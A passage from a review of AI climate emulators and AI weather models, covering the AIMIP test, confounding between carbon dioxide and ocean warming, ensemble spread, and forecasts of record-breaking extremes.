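| Land model of Lahlou and colleagues | 2,048 simulations together | Fortran, one simulation after another | 24 |
| legoESM atmosphere, 20 km grid | One A100 | legoESM on 128 ordinary cores | 7.2 |

The two largest figures are the least useful for judging whether to replace Fortran, because a computing centre would normally run many Fortran simulations at once and JAX code can be slow on ordinary processors. Koldunov and colleagues found that individual routines in FESOM2-JAX ran about 2.7 times slower on these processors than in Fortran.

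Agents have therefore weakened the complaint about old code more than the complaint about speed. A translation that once took years can now take weeks, which matters to groups that could never undertake one before. But a model that runs four times faster can use cells only about 1.6 times narrower for the same computing time. Emulators also remain much faster. FESOM2-JAX simulates about 21 years of ocean and sea ice a day on one A100, while the emulator SamudrACE, which also includes the atmosphere, simulates about 1,500 years a day on one graphics processor.

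## Can a learned model predict a climate it has never seen?

An emulator's speed helps with long-term projections only if the emulator responds correctly to conditions missing from its training data. In the 2080s the air will contain more carbon dioxide than at any time in ERA5, and the sea surface will be warmer. The proportion between the two may also change. Because they have risen together so far, the historical record shows little about what happens when they diverge.

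### Why many models fit the same history

Carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature both affect the air over land. A warmer ocean gives more heat and moisture to the air, and winds carry them over the continents. Carbon dioxide also acts directly, through its effect on infrared radiation, even before the ocean has warmed. A record in which both rise together shows their combined effect but not how much comes from each, a problem statisticians call confounding.

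An example with invented numbers shows the consequences. Suppose that land warming T depends on ocean warming S and on C, the number of times carbon dioxide has doubled:

T = aS + bC

Suppose also that during the training period the ocean warmed by 0.5 °C, carbon dioxide rose by a quarter of a doubling (about 19%), and the land warmed by 0.8 °C. Then 0.5a + 0.25b = 0.8, which simplifies to a + b/2 = 1.6. This is one equation with two unknowns. If S and C rise in the same proportion every year, more years of data only repeat the equation. Three of the many solutions are:

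| Solution | Training period | Ocean 2 °C warmer, CO₂ doubled | Ocean 4 °C warmer, CO₂ unchanged | CO₂ quadrupled, ocean not yet warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ocean (a = 1.5, b = 0.2) | 0.8 °C | 3.2 °C | 6.0 °C | 0.4 °C |
| Equal shares (a = 0.8, b = 1.6) | 0.8 °C | 3.2 °C | 3.2 °C | 3.2 °C |
| Only CO₂ (a = 0, b = 3.2) | 0.8 °C | 3.2 °C | 0 °C | 6.4 °C |

All three solutions match the record. They also give the same prediction for a change four times as large, if the ocean and carbon dioxide change in the same proportion as before. Their predictions differ when only one of the two changes. Testing them on held-out later years would not reveal this difference if the proportion stayed the same in those years.

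The real record is somewhat more informative. El Niño warms the tropical Pacific for about a year without a matching jump in carbon dioxide, so a network can learn something about the effect of the ocean alone. But that warming is regional and temporary, and a network with hundreds of millions of parameters can fit the record in far more ways than a two-parameter formula can. The proportion between ocean warming and carbon dioxide will also change in some plausible futures. For example, if governments stabilised the concentration of carbon dioxide, the ocean would keep warming long afterwards.

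Physics-based models can separate the two effects because they calculate radiation explicitly. In *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of simulations from such models for 1981–2014, both with observed sea surface temperatures. The land warmed by an average of 0.90 °C with all forcings included, and by 0.60 °C with greenhouse gases and other forcings held at pre-industrial levels. In these models, about two thirds of the land warming came through the ocean. Greenhouse gases caused much of that warming too, because they had warmed the ocean.

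### The AIMIP experiment

AIMIP is the first shared test of how AI models handle this problem. Nikolay Koldunov and Christian Lessig proposed the project in late 2024, and six groups submitted eight models to its first phase. *AIMIP Phase 1* sets these rules:

- *Training.* Developers may train the AI part of a model only on ERA5 data for 1979–2014.
- *Simulation.* Each model simulates the atmosphere from October 1978 to the end of 2024, using observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. The years 2015–2024 are the held-out test.
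- *Repeats.* Each group submits five runs per model.
- *Inputs.* Apart from the ocean and sea ice, the only input that changes with time is the seasonal cycle of sunlight. Models receive no carbon dioxide, aerosols or other human forcings.
- *Warmer oceans.* Groups repeat the simulation with the sea surface 2 °C and 4 °C warmer everywhere.

The organisers withheld the carbon dioxide concentration because it rises so steadily that it indicates the date. A network could learn that a major El Niño occurs at a certain concentration, instead of learning how the atmosphere responds to a warm Pacific. But withholding carbon dioxide does not remove the confounding. In the example above, a model without C can still match the record by setting a to 1.6, which wrongly attributes the effect of carbon dioxide to the ocean.

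The models differ widely in design, and their results fall into clear groups:

| Model | Developer | How it simulates the atmosphere | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land temperature when the ocean is 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2.1 | Ai2 | Network, six-hour steps | Too weak | Falls |
| MD-1.5 | University of Maryland | Network, one-month steps | Too weak | Falls |
| cBottle-1.3 | NVIDIA | Network that generates each moment separately | Too weak | Falls |
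| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | ArchesWeather group | Networks that predict daily averages | Closer to ERA5 | Rises, but no more than over the ocean |
| DLESyM | University of Washington and NVIDIA | Network, six-hour steps | Closer to ERA5 | Rises more than over the ocean |
| NeuralGCM and NeuralGCM-HRD | Google | Physical equations with a network | Closer to ERA5 | Rises more than over the ocean |

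The three models that cooled the land in response to a warmer ocean also warmed too little in the test decade. The results for that decade were therefore a useful warning, although they could not show how large the errors would become. DLESyM had a small advantage in this test because its training data ran to June 2016.

### Good averages, weak trends

The AI models are good at reproducing average conditions. Most came closer to ERA5 than CM4 did, a physics-based model from GFDL included for comparison. The best halved the error in quantities such as near-surface air temperature, according to Brian Henn of Ai2 (Henn, 2026, *Introducing AIMIP*). The AI models had an advantage in this comparison because they learned from ERA5, while CM4's developers did not tune it directly to ERA5. Most of the AI models also reproduced the effects of El Niño slightly better than CM4 did.

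They were less reliable on long-term change. In ERA5, the land warmed by 0.96 °C between 1981 and 2014. Baxter and colleagues give these ranges, which leave out the most extreme 5% of runs at each end:

| Source | Land warming over the 34 years |
|---|---|
| ERA5 | 0.96 °C |
| Physics-based models | 0.63 to 1.06 °C |
| AIMIP models | −0.28 to 1.18 °C |
| AIMIP models without MD-1.5 | 0.26 to 1.24 °C |

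All 34 years lie within AIMIP's training period, so the weak trends are not a failure to extrapolate. They probably have a similar cause to the drifts in long emulator runs, which is that warming of about 0.03 °C a year barely affects a training loss measured over hours to a month. In the test decade, ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 were 0.85 to 1.1 °C too cold over land.

Some of the better trends are also less convincing on inspection. Baxter and colleagues found sudden jumps in land temperature in the two ArchesWeather models. The jumps began in the stratosphere and occurred in different years between 1981 and 1994. Accounting for them lowered the ratio of land warming to ocean warming by 34% in ArchesWeather and 19% in ArchesWeatherGen.

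ACE2.1 produced very little land warming, although the original ACE2 reproduces the observed trend. The two versions differ in several details, but *AIMIP Phase 1* attributes the weaker trend mainly to the removal of carbon dioxide from the inputs. If so, the original ACE2 depends on its carbon dioxide input for warming that in physics-based models comes mostly from the ocean.

### Correct trends from the wrong inputs

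To test this, Baxter and colleagues ran the original ACE2 model 37 times with observed ocean temperatures and rising carbon dioxide, then 37 times with the same ocean temperatures but carbon dioxide fixed at its average over the training years. The land warmed in the runs with rising carbon dioxide, but that warming disappeared when carbon dioxide was fixed, as did nearly all the warming higher in the tropical atmosphere.

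ACE2 therefore resembles the "only CO₂" solution in the example. It would probably predict too little warming over land in a scenario where carbon dioxide levels off and the ocean keeps warming. Comparing its standard run with ERA5 would not reveal this problem, because the trend in that run is realistic.

The result also shows that separate inputs are not enough. Beucler and colleagues propose that AI climate models should, at a minimum, let researchers change each forcing independently. ACE2 formally meets that requirement because carbon dioxide is one of its inputs, but its training data did not show what happens when carbon dioxide changes alone.

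The opposite error occurs in the stratosphere. Rising carbon dioxide and ozone loss have cooled it in recent decades. Most of the AIMIP models reproduce this cooling, although they receive neither as an input. They have probably linked it to the warming of the sea surface, which happened at the same time. If so, they give the right answer for the past but would wrongly predict stratospheric cooling if the ocean warmed without changes in carbon dioxide or ozone.

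cBottle shows that a network can also find another clock when carbon dioxide is missing. High above the equator, the wind switches between easterly and westerly about every 14 months, in a cycle that the atmosphere generates by itself. cBottle matched this cycle almost perfectly from 1980 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.98, but from 2015 to 2024 the correlation was −0.1. It cannot simulate the cycle step by step, because it generates each moment without reference to the one before. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it recognised the period from the pattern of sea surface temperatures and reproduced the winds it had learned for that period.

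cBottle can predict year-to-year changes in land temperature in years it was not trained on, so memorisation does not explain all of its skill. After Baxter and colleagues removed the long-term trend, the model's yearly land temperatures had a correlation of 0.87 with ERA5 in the test decade, compared with 0.78 in the training period. It can do this because the ocean largely determines these changes and cBottle generates the atmosphere from ocean temperatures.

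Physics-based models also fail some of these tests. Their upper tropical air warms almost twice as fast as in ERA5, and several AI models come closer to the ERA5 rate. Neither kind of model reproduces the full strength of a summer wind trend over Europe, even though the AI models had that trend in their training data. An AI model that differs from physics-based models is therefore not always wrong. The evidence that ACE2 gets land warming wrong is stronger, because established physics explains why a warmer ocean should warm the land.

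### What happens when only the ocean warms

Nobody has observed the ocean suddenly warming by 4 °C, so AIMIP has no measurements to check these runs against. But physics-based models agree that air over the ocean warms by about as much as the water, and that air over land warms more because the land surface is drier, so a model that shows the continents cooling is almost certainly wrong.

One possible cause is how developers handle grid cells that contain no sea. Many networks need a number in every cell, so developers fill the land with artificial sea temperatures. cBottle, MD-1.5 and the ArchesWeather models use values that stay fixed when the ocean warms. DLESyM interpolates between the nearest seas, so its values rise in the warmer runs, which may have helped it to warm the land. But the filling method cannot explain all the differences, because the ArchesWeather models warmed the land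 despite their fixed values, and ACE2.1 cooled it without artificial values.

*The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature Warming* (Zhang, 2025) examined more quantities in a separate experiment. It compared cBottle, ACE2 and NeuralGCM with AM4, the atmosphere component of CM4, in ten-year runs with the sea surface 2 °C warmer. The ACE2 runs used the same carbon dioxide concentration with and without the warming.

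| Response to an ocean 2 °C warmer | cBottle | ACE2 | NeuralGCM | AM4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air near the land surface | Warms too little | Warms in some places, cools in others | Warms more than over the ocean | Warms more than over the ocean |
| Upper air in the tropics | Little extra warming | Little extra warming | Strong extra warming | Strong extra warming |
| Increase in extreme tropical rain, per °C | 4.5% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
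| Planet's energy balance | Gains energy | Loses energy, but less than in AM4 | Not available | Loses energy |

Rainfall was the most encouraging result. All three AI models increased global precipitation by about as much as AM4, roughly 3% per degree. ACE2 and NeuralGCM also made wet regions wetter and dry subtropical regions drier, as physics-based models do. Zhang suggests that the models could do this because the historical record already shows that warm air can hold more moisture and that very moist air produces more rain. A network can learn both relationships by comparing different places and days. Even so, the totals partly depend on errors that cancel. In a warmer climate, the AI models tend to start heavy rain at too low a humidity, but they increase the heaviest rain too little.

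The most serious failure was in cBottle's energy balance. A warmer planet should lose more energy to space, which eventually stops the warming. In cBottle, the warmer planet reflected so much less sunlight that it gained energy overall. If the ocean in the simulation could respond, it would warm without limit. When Zhang warmed only one patch of ocean at a time, cBottle lost energy as it should. Warming in a single patch resembles El Niño, which the training data include, but uniform warming of the whole ocean does not.

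NeuralGCM came closest to AM4, probably because it calculates large-scale air movement with physical equations. These link temperatures in different places to the winds between them, so a warmer ocean also warms the air over land. But NeuralGCM cooled the stratosphere too much, as one would expect if its network had learned to treat the effect of carbon dioxide as an effect of ocean temperature. The physical equations therefore protect against confounding only in the parts of the climate they represent. NeuralGCM also became unstable with one set of ocean temperatures and on some types of processor.

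### Training on climates with more carbon dioxide

One response is to train emulators on more than the historical record. ACE2-SOM, a version of ACE2 with a simplified ocean, learned from simulations by the physics-based model SHiELD and reproduced a climate it had not seen, with three times the carbon dioxide level of 1997. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024) found in *ACE2-SOM* that the emulator's errors in average surface temperature and rainfall were 74% and 70% smaller than those of SHiELD run on a coarser grid, with cells about 400 km wide.

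But in all the training climates, the ocean had fully adjusted to the carbon dioxide. In terms of the earlier example, the test kept the two inputs in nearly their usual proportion.

A sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide breaks that proportion, because the ocean takes time to warm. The simplified ocean follows

ρch ∂T/∂t = F + Q

where T is the temperature of the ocean's upper layer, h its depth, ρ the density of water and c its heat capacity. F is the heat arriving from the air, and Q is a fixed term for the heat that currents would carry. An extra 8 watts per square metre, for example, would warm a layer 50 m deep by only about 1.3 °C in a year. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere therefore warms over several years, along with the ocean.

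*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2 in global machine learned weather-climate emulators* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lower atmosphere in ACE2-SOM reached its final state in about 90 days and the stratosphere in less than 15. The air became much warmer and moister without receiving the energy this requires. The network had apparently learned which climate corresponds to each level of carbon dioxide, but not how the atmosphere reaches that climate.

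The rule that conserves water then created another error. The network had added a large amount of moisture to the air without a matching increase in evaporation. To balance the water budget, the program cut global precipitation by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times the reduction in SHiELD. A conservation rule can make the totals agree, but it can't identify which predicted quantity is wrong.

Clark and colleagues found the confounding directly by changing carbon dioxide while holding the temperature and humidity of the air and surface fixed. Infrared emission from the ground and sea depends on their temperature, so it should not have changed, but in ACE2-SOM it did. The training data included no case with high carbon dioxide and a cool surface, so the model treated the gas as a sign of a warm surface. Training on a simulation in which carbon dioxide rises by 2% a year did not solve the problem,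 because the ocean still warms as the gas increases.

### Varying the ocean and carbon dioxide independently

In 2026 the Ai2 team and its partners at GFDL designed simulations to separate the two effects. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years, raising the sea surface temperature by 1 °C a year. Every 30 days they also changed the carbon dioxide concentration at random:

X(t) = 2ⁿ X₀

Here n is a random number between −2 and 2, and X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level. The concentration can therefore range from a quarter of the 1997 level to 16 times that level, whatever the ocean temperature. Such a world could not exist, but it provides the missing equation. If the land in the earlier example warms by 1.5 °C when the ocean alone warms by 1 °C, then a is 1.5, and the historical record gives b = 0.2.

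The team trained a new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, on 90 simulated years, with 30 each from historical simulations, settled climates and the random runs. This was at least 25% less data than either earlier emulator used. For comparison, the team trained the same network on 90 simulated years that included no random runs.

| Test | Earlier emulator | ACE2S-SHiELD+ |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ocean warming, carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level | Global air temperature rises by only 0.3 °C from 1980 to 2020 | Close to SHiELD |
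| Ocean 4 °C warmer, carbon dioxide as observed | Land cools | Typical regional error of 0.22 °C in the warming |
| Carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled, simplified ocean | Lower atmosphere adjusts in about 90 days | Follows SHiELD over ten years |

None of these three tests was part of the training. In SHiELD, quadrupling carbon dioxide quickly reduces cloud over the oceans, so the planet reflects less sunlight. The new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, also reproduced this more subtle effect in the right regions, although clouds are not among its outputs.

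The random runs made most of the difference. The comparison network, which had the newer design and the mixture of other simulations but no random runs, did somewhat better but still had not reached the correct climate ten years after the quadrupling. Clark and colleagues also tested a physical constraint, a rule that conserves the atmosphere's total energy, but it helped less than the random runs did. It slowed the false adjustment in networks trained without random runs but did not correct it. Networks trained with random runs approximately conserved energy even without the rule.

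Another solution is to calculate the direct effect of carbon dioxide with physical equations. Mahesh and colleagues did this in 2026 by adding the heating from a conventional radiation formula to ACE's prediction every six hours. Together with changes to the network, this made rainfall respond as expected to a sudden increase in carbon dioxide. But they used prescribed ocean temperatures, and their formula covered only cloud-free air. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in long simulations with an ocean that responds.

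In one of four 1,000-year runs of ACE2S-SHiELD+, the stratosphere suddenly lost nearly all its water in year 506, and the global air temperature then rose by 1.6 °C in about eight years. Clark and colleagues do not know why, although their comparisons suggest that the random runs were not the main cause. The emulator also has prescribed sea ice and no ocean currents, and carbon dioxide is the only human forcing it includes. Aerosols will be harder to add because they vary from region to region and would need many more combinations in the training data, whereas carbon dioxide has nearly the same concentration everywhere, so one number describes it.

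### From the reference model to the Earth

The 0.22 °C error is the difference between ACE2S-SHiELD+ and SHiELD. The result shows that a network can learn the separate effects of ocean temperature and carbon dioxide from suitable data, so emulators are not limited to repeating past correlations. But the emulator also reproduces SHiELD's errors, and emulators of two models with different climate sensitivities would reproduce that difference.

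Training on observations could correct some of SHiELD's errors, but nobody can vary the real ocean and carbon dioxide at random. An emulator would have to learn present conditions from ERA5 and the separate effects of each forcing from simulations. Clark and colleagues leave open whether such an emulator could be more accurate than physics-based models for the observed period and still respond plausibly to new forcings.

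Researchers could test this with two physics-based models that have different climate sensitivities. They would treat model A as the Earth and train an emulator on A's simulation of 1979–2014, in place of ERA5, and on random-forcing runs from model B. The training data would include no simulations of warmer climates from A. The emulator would then predict how A responds to a warmer ocean, a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide and a full emissions scenario. Researchers could check these predictions by running A under the same conditions, which they can't do with the real Earth.

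The emulator would have to come closer to A than B does. If it only matched B, the historical data would have added nothing to its projections. If it beat B for many pairs of models, it would have used a record of one changing climate to correct another model's response, as developers need it to do for the Earth. The test should include an interactive ocean and aerosols, since errors in either could change the result.

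Success would show that the method can work, but not that a particular projection is right, because physics-based models share some errors, such as the wrong pattern of warming in the tropical Pacific. To test a projection, researchers can only freeze a model's parameters now and compare its predictions with the climate as it changes. AIMIP's test decade was a short version of this check. A longer check will be most informative if carbon dioxide, aerosols and ocean temperature stop changing in the same proportions as in the past.

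## Do AI ensembles capture uncertainty and extremes?

Planners could use an emulator's thousands of simulated years to estimate the odds of rare floods and heatwaves. But a large ensemble gives the right odds only if its runs differ by the right amount. If an emulator makes summers too similar, simulating another ten thousand years will make its estimate of heatwave odds more precise without correcting it.

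### Dividing up the variance

Lehner and colleagues divided the uncertainty in climate projections into internal variability, model uncertainty and scenario uncertainty. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, use a related formula for simulations of the recent past, where there is no choice of scenario:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | M, T)] + E[Var(E[Y | M, T] | T)] + Var(E[Y | T])

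Here Y is a quantity such as the temperature at one place, M is the model, T is the month and E denotes an average. The first two terms are internal variability and model uncertainty, calculated for each month and then averaged. The third is forced variability, which is how much the average over all models changes from month to month.

"Forced" has an unusual meaning here because the simulations use observed sea surface temperatures. The seasons, El Niño and ocean warming therefore all count as outside influences on the atmosphere.

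An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Two models each make two runs, and the table gives temperatures in °C after subtracting each model's long-term average:

| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −11, −9 | 9, 11 |
| Model B | −13, −11 | 11, 13 |

Every run is 1 °C from its own model's average for that month, so internal variability is 1. In July the model averages are 10 and 12, each 1 °C from their joint average of 11. The January model averages are also 1 °C from their joint average, so model uncertainty is 1 too. The joint average is −11 in January and 11 in July, so forced variability is 121. The total is 123.

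### AI and physics-based ensembles compared

Landsberg and colleagues applied this formula to monthly temperatures over land for 1979–2014. They used five runs from each of five AIMIP models: ACE2.1, DLESyM, the two ArchesWeather models and a version of the hybrid NeuralGCM. They compared these with 10 to 21 runs from each of five physics-based CMIP6 models. They treated cBottle and MD-1.5 separately because their runs varied far too little and both use diffusion, a method that generates a state by gradually removing noise from a random pattern.

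| Variance of monthly land temperature, in K² | Five AI models | Five physics-based models | cBottle and MD-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal variability | 2.37 (2.21–2.56) | 2.84 (2.63–3.09) | 0.91 (0.65–1.18) |
| Model uncertainty | 0.73 (0.64–0.82) | 2.18 (1.76–2.53) | Not calculated |

Internal variability is 17% lower in the five AI models than in the physics-based ones, and model uncertainty is a third as large. The ranges in brackets show how these results change when different months are sampled and when one model is left out.

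The true gap in model uncertainty between the AI and physics-based models is probably wider. Averaging five runs leaves some chance fluctuation, which makes models look more different than they are. On average, this adds a fifth of the internal variability to the estimate. Subtracting it leaves about 0.26 K² for the AI models and 1.6 K² for the physics-based ones. The AI figure also covers fewer than five independent models, since ArchesWeatherGen adds corrections to the output of ArchesWeather.

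The AI ensemble has milder extremes too. On average over land, its threshold for the hottest 1% of months is more than 1 °C lower than in the physics-based ensemble. To find the cause, Landsberg and colleagues combined the month-by-month average of one model with the run-to-run differences of another and recalculated the extremes. They attributed 86% of the gap to forced variability, mainly a weaker seasonal cycle in the AI models, and little to weaker internal variability. For 12-month averages, the gap is only 0.27 °C, and internal variability accounts for 53% of it.

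### Which spread fits the observed climate?

The physics-based ensemble may itself be wrong, so Landsberg and colleagues also compared both ensembles with ERA5. At each location they divided the ensemble's temperatures into ten equal groups, from coldest to warmest, and counted how many ERA5 values fell into each. If the spread is right, each group should contain 10% of the ERA5 values. Too many fall into the outer groups when the ensemble is too narrow, and too many into the middle groups when it is too wide.

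| Typical departure from 10%, in percentage points | Five AI models | Five physics-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly land temperature | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 12-month average land temperature | 2.3 | 0.2 |

For single months, the AI ensemble is slightly too narrow and the physics-based one is too wide by a larger margin. The physics-based models simulate too many very warm months, so part of the 1 °C gap in hot extremes comes from their error. Their errors in average temperature are also larger, ranging from 0.9 °C too cold to 2.8 °C too warm. The seven AI models range from 0.5 °C too cold to 0.2 °C too warm, but they were trained on ERA5 data for the same years.

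For 12-month averages, which matter more for climate, the result is reversed, and the AI ensemble's spread is too narrow over most of the world's land. Its weak warming trends probably contribute, because a stronger trend would spread out the yearly values more. The near-perfect figure for the physics-based models makes their spread look somewhat better than it is, because it averages regions where the spread is too wide with regions where it is too narrow.

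Even a modest shortfall in variability greatly lowers the estimated probability of rare events. Suppose temperature fluctuations follow a bell curve and the physics-based figure for internal variability is correct. The standard deviation in the AI ensemble would then be about 9% too small. An event with a true probability of 1 in 10,000 would have a probability of about 1 in 43,000 in the emulators, and simulating more years would not reveal the error.

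### Why agreement between AI models is weak evidence

A narrow spread among models is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. The AIMIP models all learned the seasonal cycle from ERA5, so they agree on it whether or not ERA5 is right. When the AIMIP organisers made the ocean 2 °C warmer, a condition missing from ERA5, model uncertainty over land in the five AI models rose from 0.73 to 1.42 K². The runs of ACE2.1 also moved much further apart, with its internal variability rising from 2.15 to 3.93 K².

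Models can also share an error outside their training period. In 2015–2024, all seven AI models that Landsberg and colleagues examined were too cold on average, by 0.07 to 1.15 °C, so the mean of the seven would also have been too cold.

If b is an error that all the models share, the expected squared error of the ensemble average is

b² + M/m + I/(mn)

where m is the number of models, n is the number of runs per model, M is model uncertainty and I is internal variability. Take a shared error of 1 °C, five models, and the AI figures for land temperature, with M corrected to 0.26. Five runs of each model give 1 + 0.05 + 0.09 = 1.14 K². A thousand runs of each give 1.05 K². The error has barely changed, but the part that the ensemble can measure, which is the last two terms, has shrunk by nearly two thirds. The estimate therefore looks much more precise without being much more accurate.

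Training on one dataset is especially risky for extremes, because datasets disagree about when extremes occurred. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) counts local heat records over land in 2022, where each case is one grid cell at one time. ERA5 contains about 623,000 cases, and the starting states of ECMWF's main forecast contain about 796,000. Only 317,000 appear in both.

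Physics-based models share errors too, but their developers chose different formulas and calibrated the models separately, so agreement between them is somewhat better evidence than agreement between AI models. An AI ensemble would be more informative if its models learned from different reanalyses and different physics-based models.

### Storms missing from the training data

A large ensemble is most valuable for events stronger than any on record, but a network has had no chance to learn from such events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by training the weather model FourCastNet without strong storms. They removed every ERA5 state from 1979–2015 in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including nearly all cyclones of Category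 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-step hurricane scale. For comparison, they trained some copies on all the data and others with a random quarter removed but the strong storms kept.

They then forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023, whose central pressures fell below 970 hPa. Copies that had trained on strong storms predicted them fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. In copies without that training, the storms stopped strengthening at around 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in the training data, these copies predicted that it would weaken. Their global forecasts and cyclone tracks were about as good as those of the other copies, so the usual accuracy scores did not show this problem.

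Removing strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data did less harm. Model copies trained without strong western Pacific storms still predicted intense ones there, apparently because they had learned from Atlantic hurricanes. For 3 of 13 storms, they did about as well as copies trained on all the data. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, probably because they get their energy differently from tropical cyclones.

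The University of Chicago group found the same kind of learning in a real event. In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 km across. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI weather models, Google's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

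The training data included many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere that produced as much rain. To test whether GraphCast had learned from them, Sun and colleagues trained it further on altered data, in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 mm in 12 hours. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

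This is good evidence that GraphCast applies what it learns in one region to another. It is weaker evidence that it cannot extrapolate from weaker storms, because GraphCast learned a false rule from the altered data, that very moist air brings no more than 30 mm of rain. Removing the storms, as in the cyclone experiment, would have been a fairer test of extrapolation but would have meant retraining GraphCast from scratch. Even with the original training, its five-day forecasts for five storms of about 90 mm or more reached only 30 to 60 mm, though its training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to smoothing.

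*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a contrasting result for StormGen, a network that generates the rainfall of a storm from beginning to end. Its developers withheld the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of length and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and StormGen still generated many storms in that range. However, they gave it the first rainfall of each storm and instructed it to generate an extreme one, so the test shows that StormGen can produce such storms but not that it produces them at the right frequency.

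### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Withholding data is an artificial test, so other researchers have examined real record-breaking weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked for 2020 values more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, again counting each grid cell and time separately. They compared GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

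The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all days, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

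Several studies from later in 2026 dispute this interpretation. The three AI models predict the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES predicts one possible outcome, which can be extreme. Suppose a perfect forecast gives an average of 38 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The temperature will break the record on 16% of such days, and will average 41.1 °C on those days. If researchers examine only those days, the forecast average looks 3.1 °C too cold. On days above 42 °C, it looks 4.7 °C too cold. Even a perfect forecast of the average would therefore show an error that grows with the margin by which the record is broken.

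Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, and HRES still did better on the other measures they used, including one that counts false alarms. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that the ranking depends strongly on the measure. HRES does better when only the days with extremes count, and AI models usually do better when false alarms are penalised more heavily than misses. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applies the same statistical correction to every model and finds that GraphCast and FuXi are the most informative about extremes in most cases, including at record thresholds.

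In a more direct test, Wessel and colleagues compared two AI models that predict a range of outcomes, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but the AI models still gave better probabilities for records than the corrected ensemble.

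The size of the AI models' advantage depends on the data used to score the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational starting states, which the AI models had also been trained on. Most of the advantage disappeared when the forecasts were scored against ERA5. It was smaller but clear against data from 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of records were above every AI forecast and 62–63% were above every physics-based one.

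*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind. All four scored better than ECMWF's ensemble for heat and cold records, while the results for wind were mixed. For heat two days ahead, the advantage grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. But only 28 cases were that extreme, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the improvement at the old record came from cases in which no record was broken.

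Results for tropical cyclones are similar. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined 178 of them and found that operational AI ensembles improved on ECMWF's in several respects. Better training data also helps. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a version of WeatherNext, trained on a cyclone database as well as global weather data, that predicts storm intensity better than specialised regional models. The claim that AI weather models generally fail on record-breaking events therefore no longer holds, at least for heat and cold. The result of the FourCastNet cyclone experiment remains valid, but nobody has repeated the experiment with the newer ensembles.

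### How far forecasts carry over to climate

Success in forecasting extremes is only limited evidence that a model can simulate climate well. A forecast made a few days before a heatwave starts from measurements that already include the high pressure and much of the hot, dry air. An emulator running for decades has to produce these conditions itself, and at the right frequency. For example, ArchesWeatherGen had the largest advantage of the four AI ensembles for heat records two days ahead, but in AIMIP a version of it simulated no more warming over land than over the ocean when the sea surface was 4 °C warmer.

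Learning from other regions also has a limit. As *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out, a local record may be well within the range of a global training set. In a warmer climate, a network could simulate new extremes in northern France from what it has learned about southern Spain. But the hottest regions would reach temperatures found nowhere in the training data. Sun and colleagues call such events global gray swans, and the evidence from forecasts is weakest for them.

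Failures carry over more readily to long simulations. If a network starts with a cyclone and cannot strengthen it to a given intensity, it is unlikely to generate a cyclone of that intensity in a long simulation. The exception is a failure caused by smoothing, because newer emulators such as ACE2.5 are trained in a way that largely avoids smoothing.

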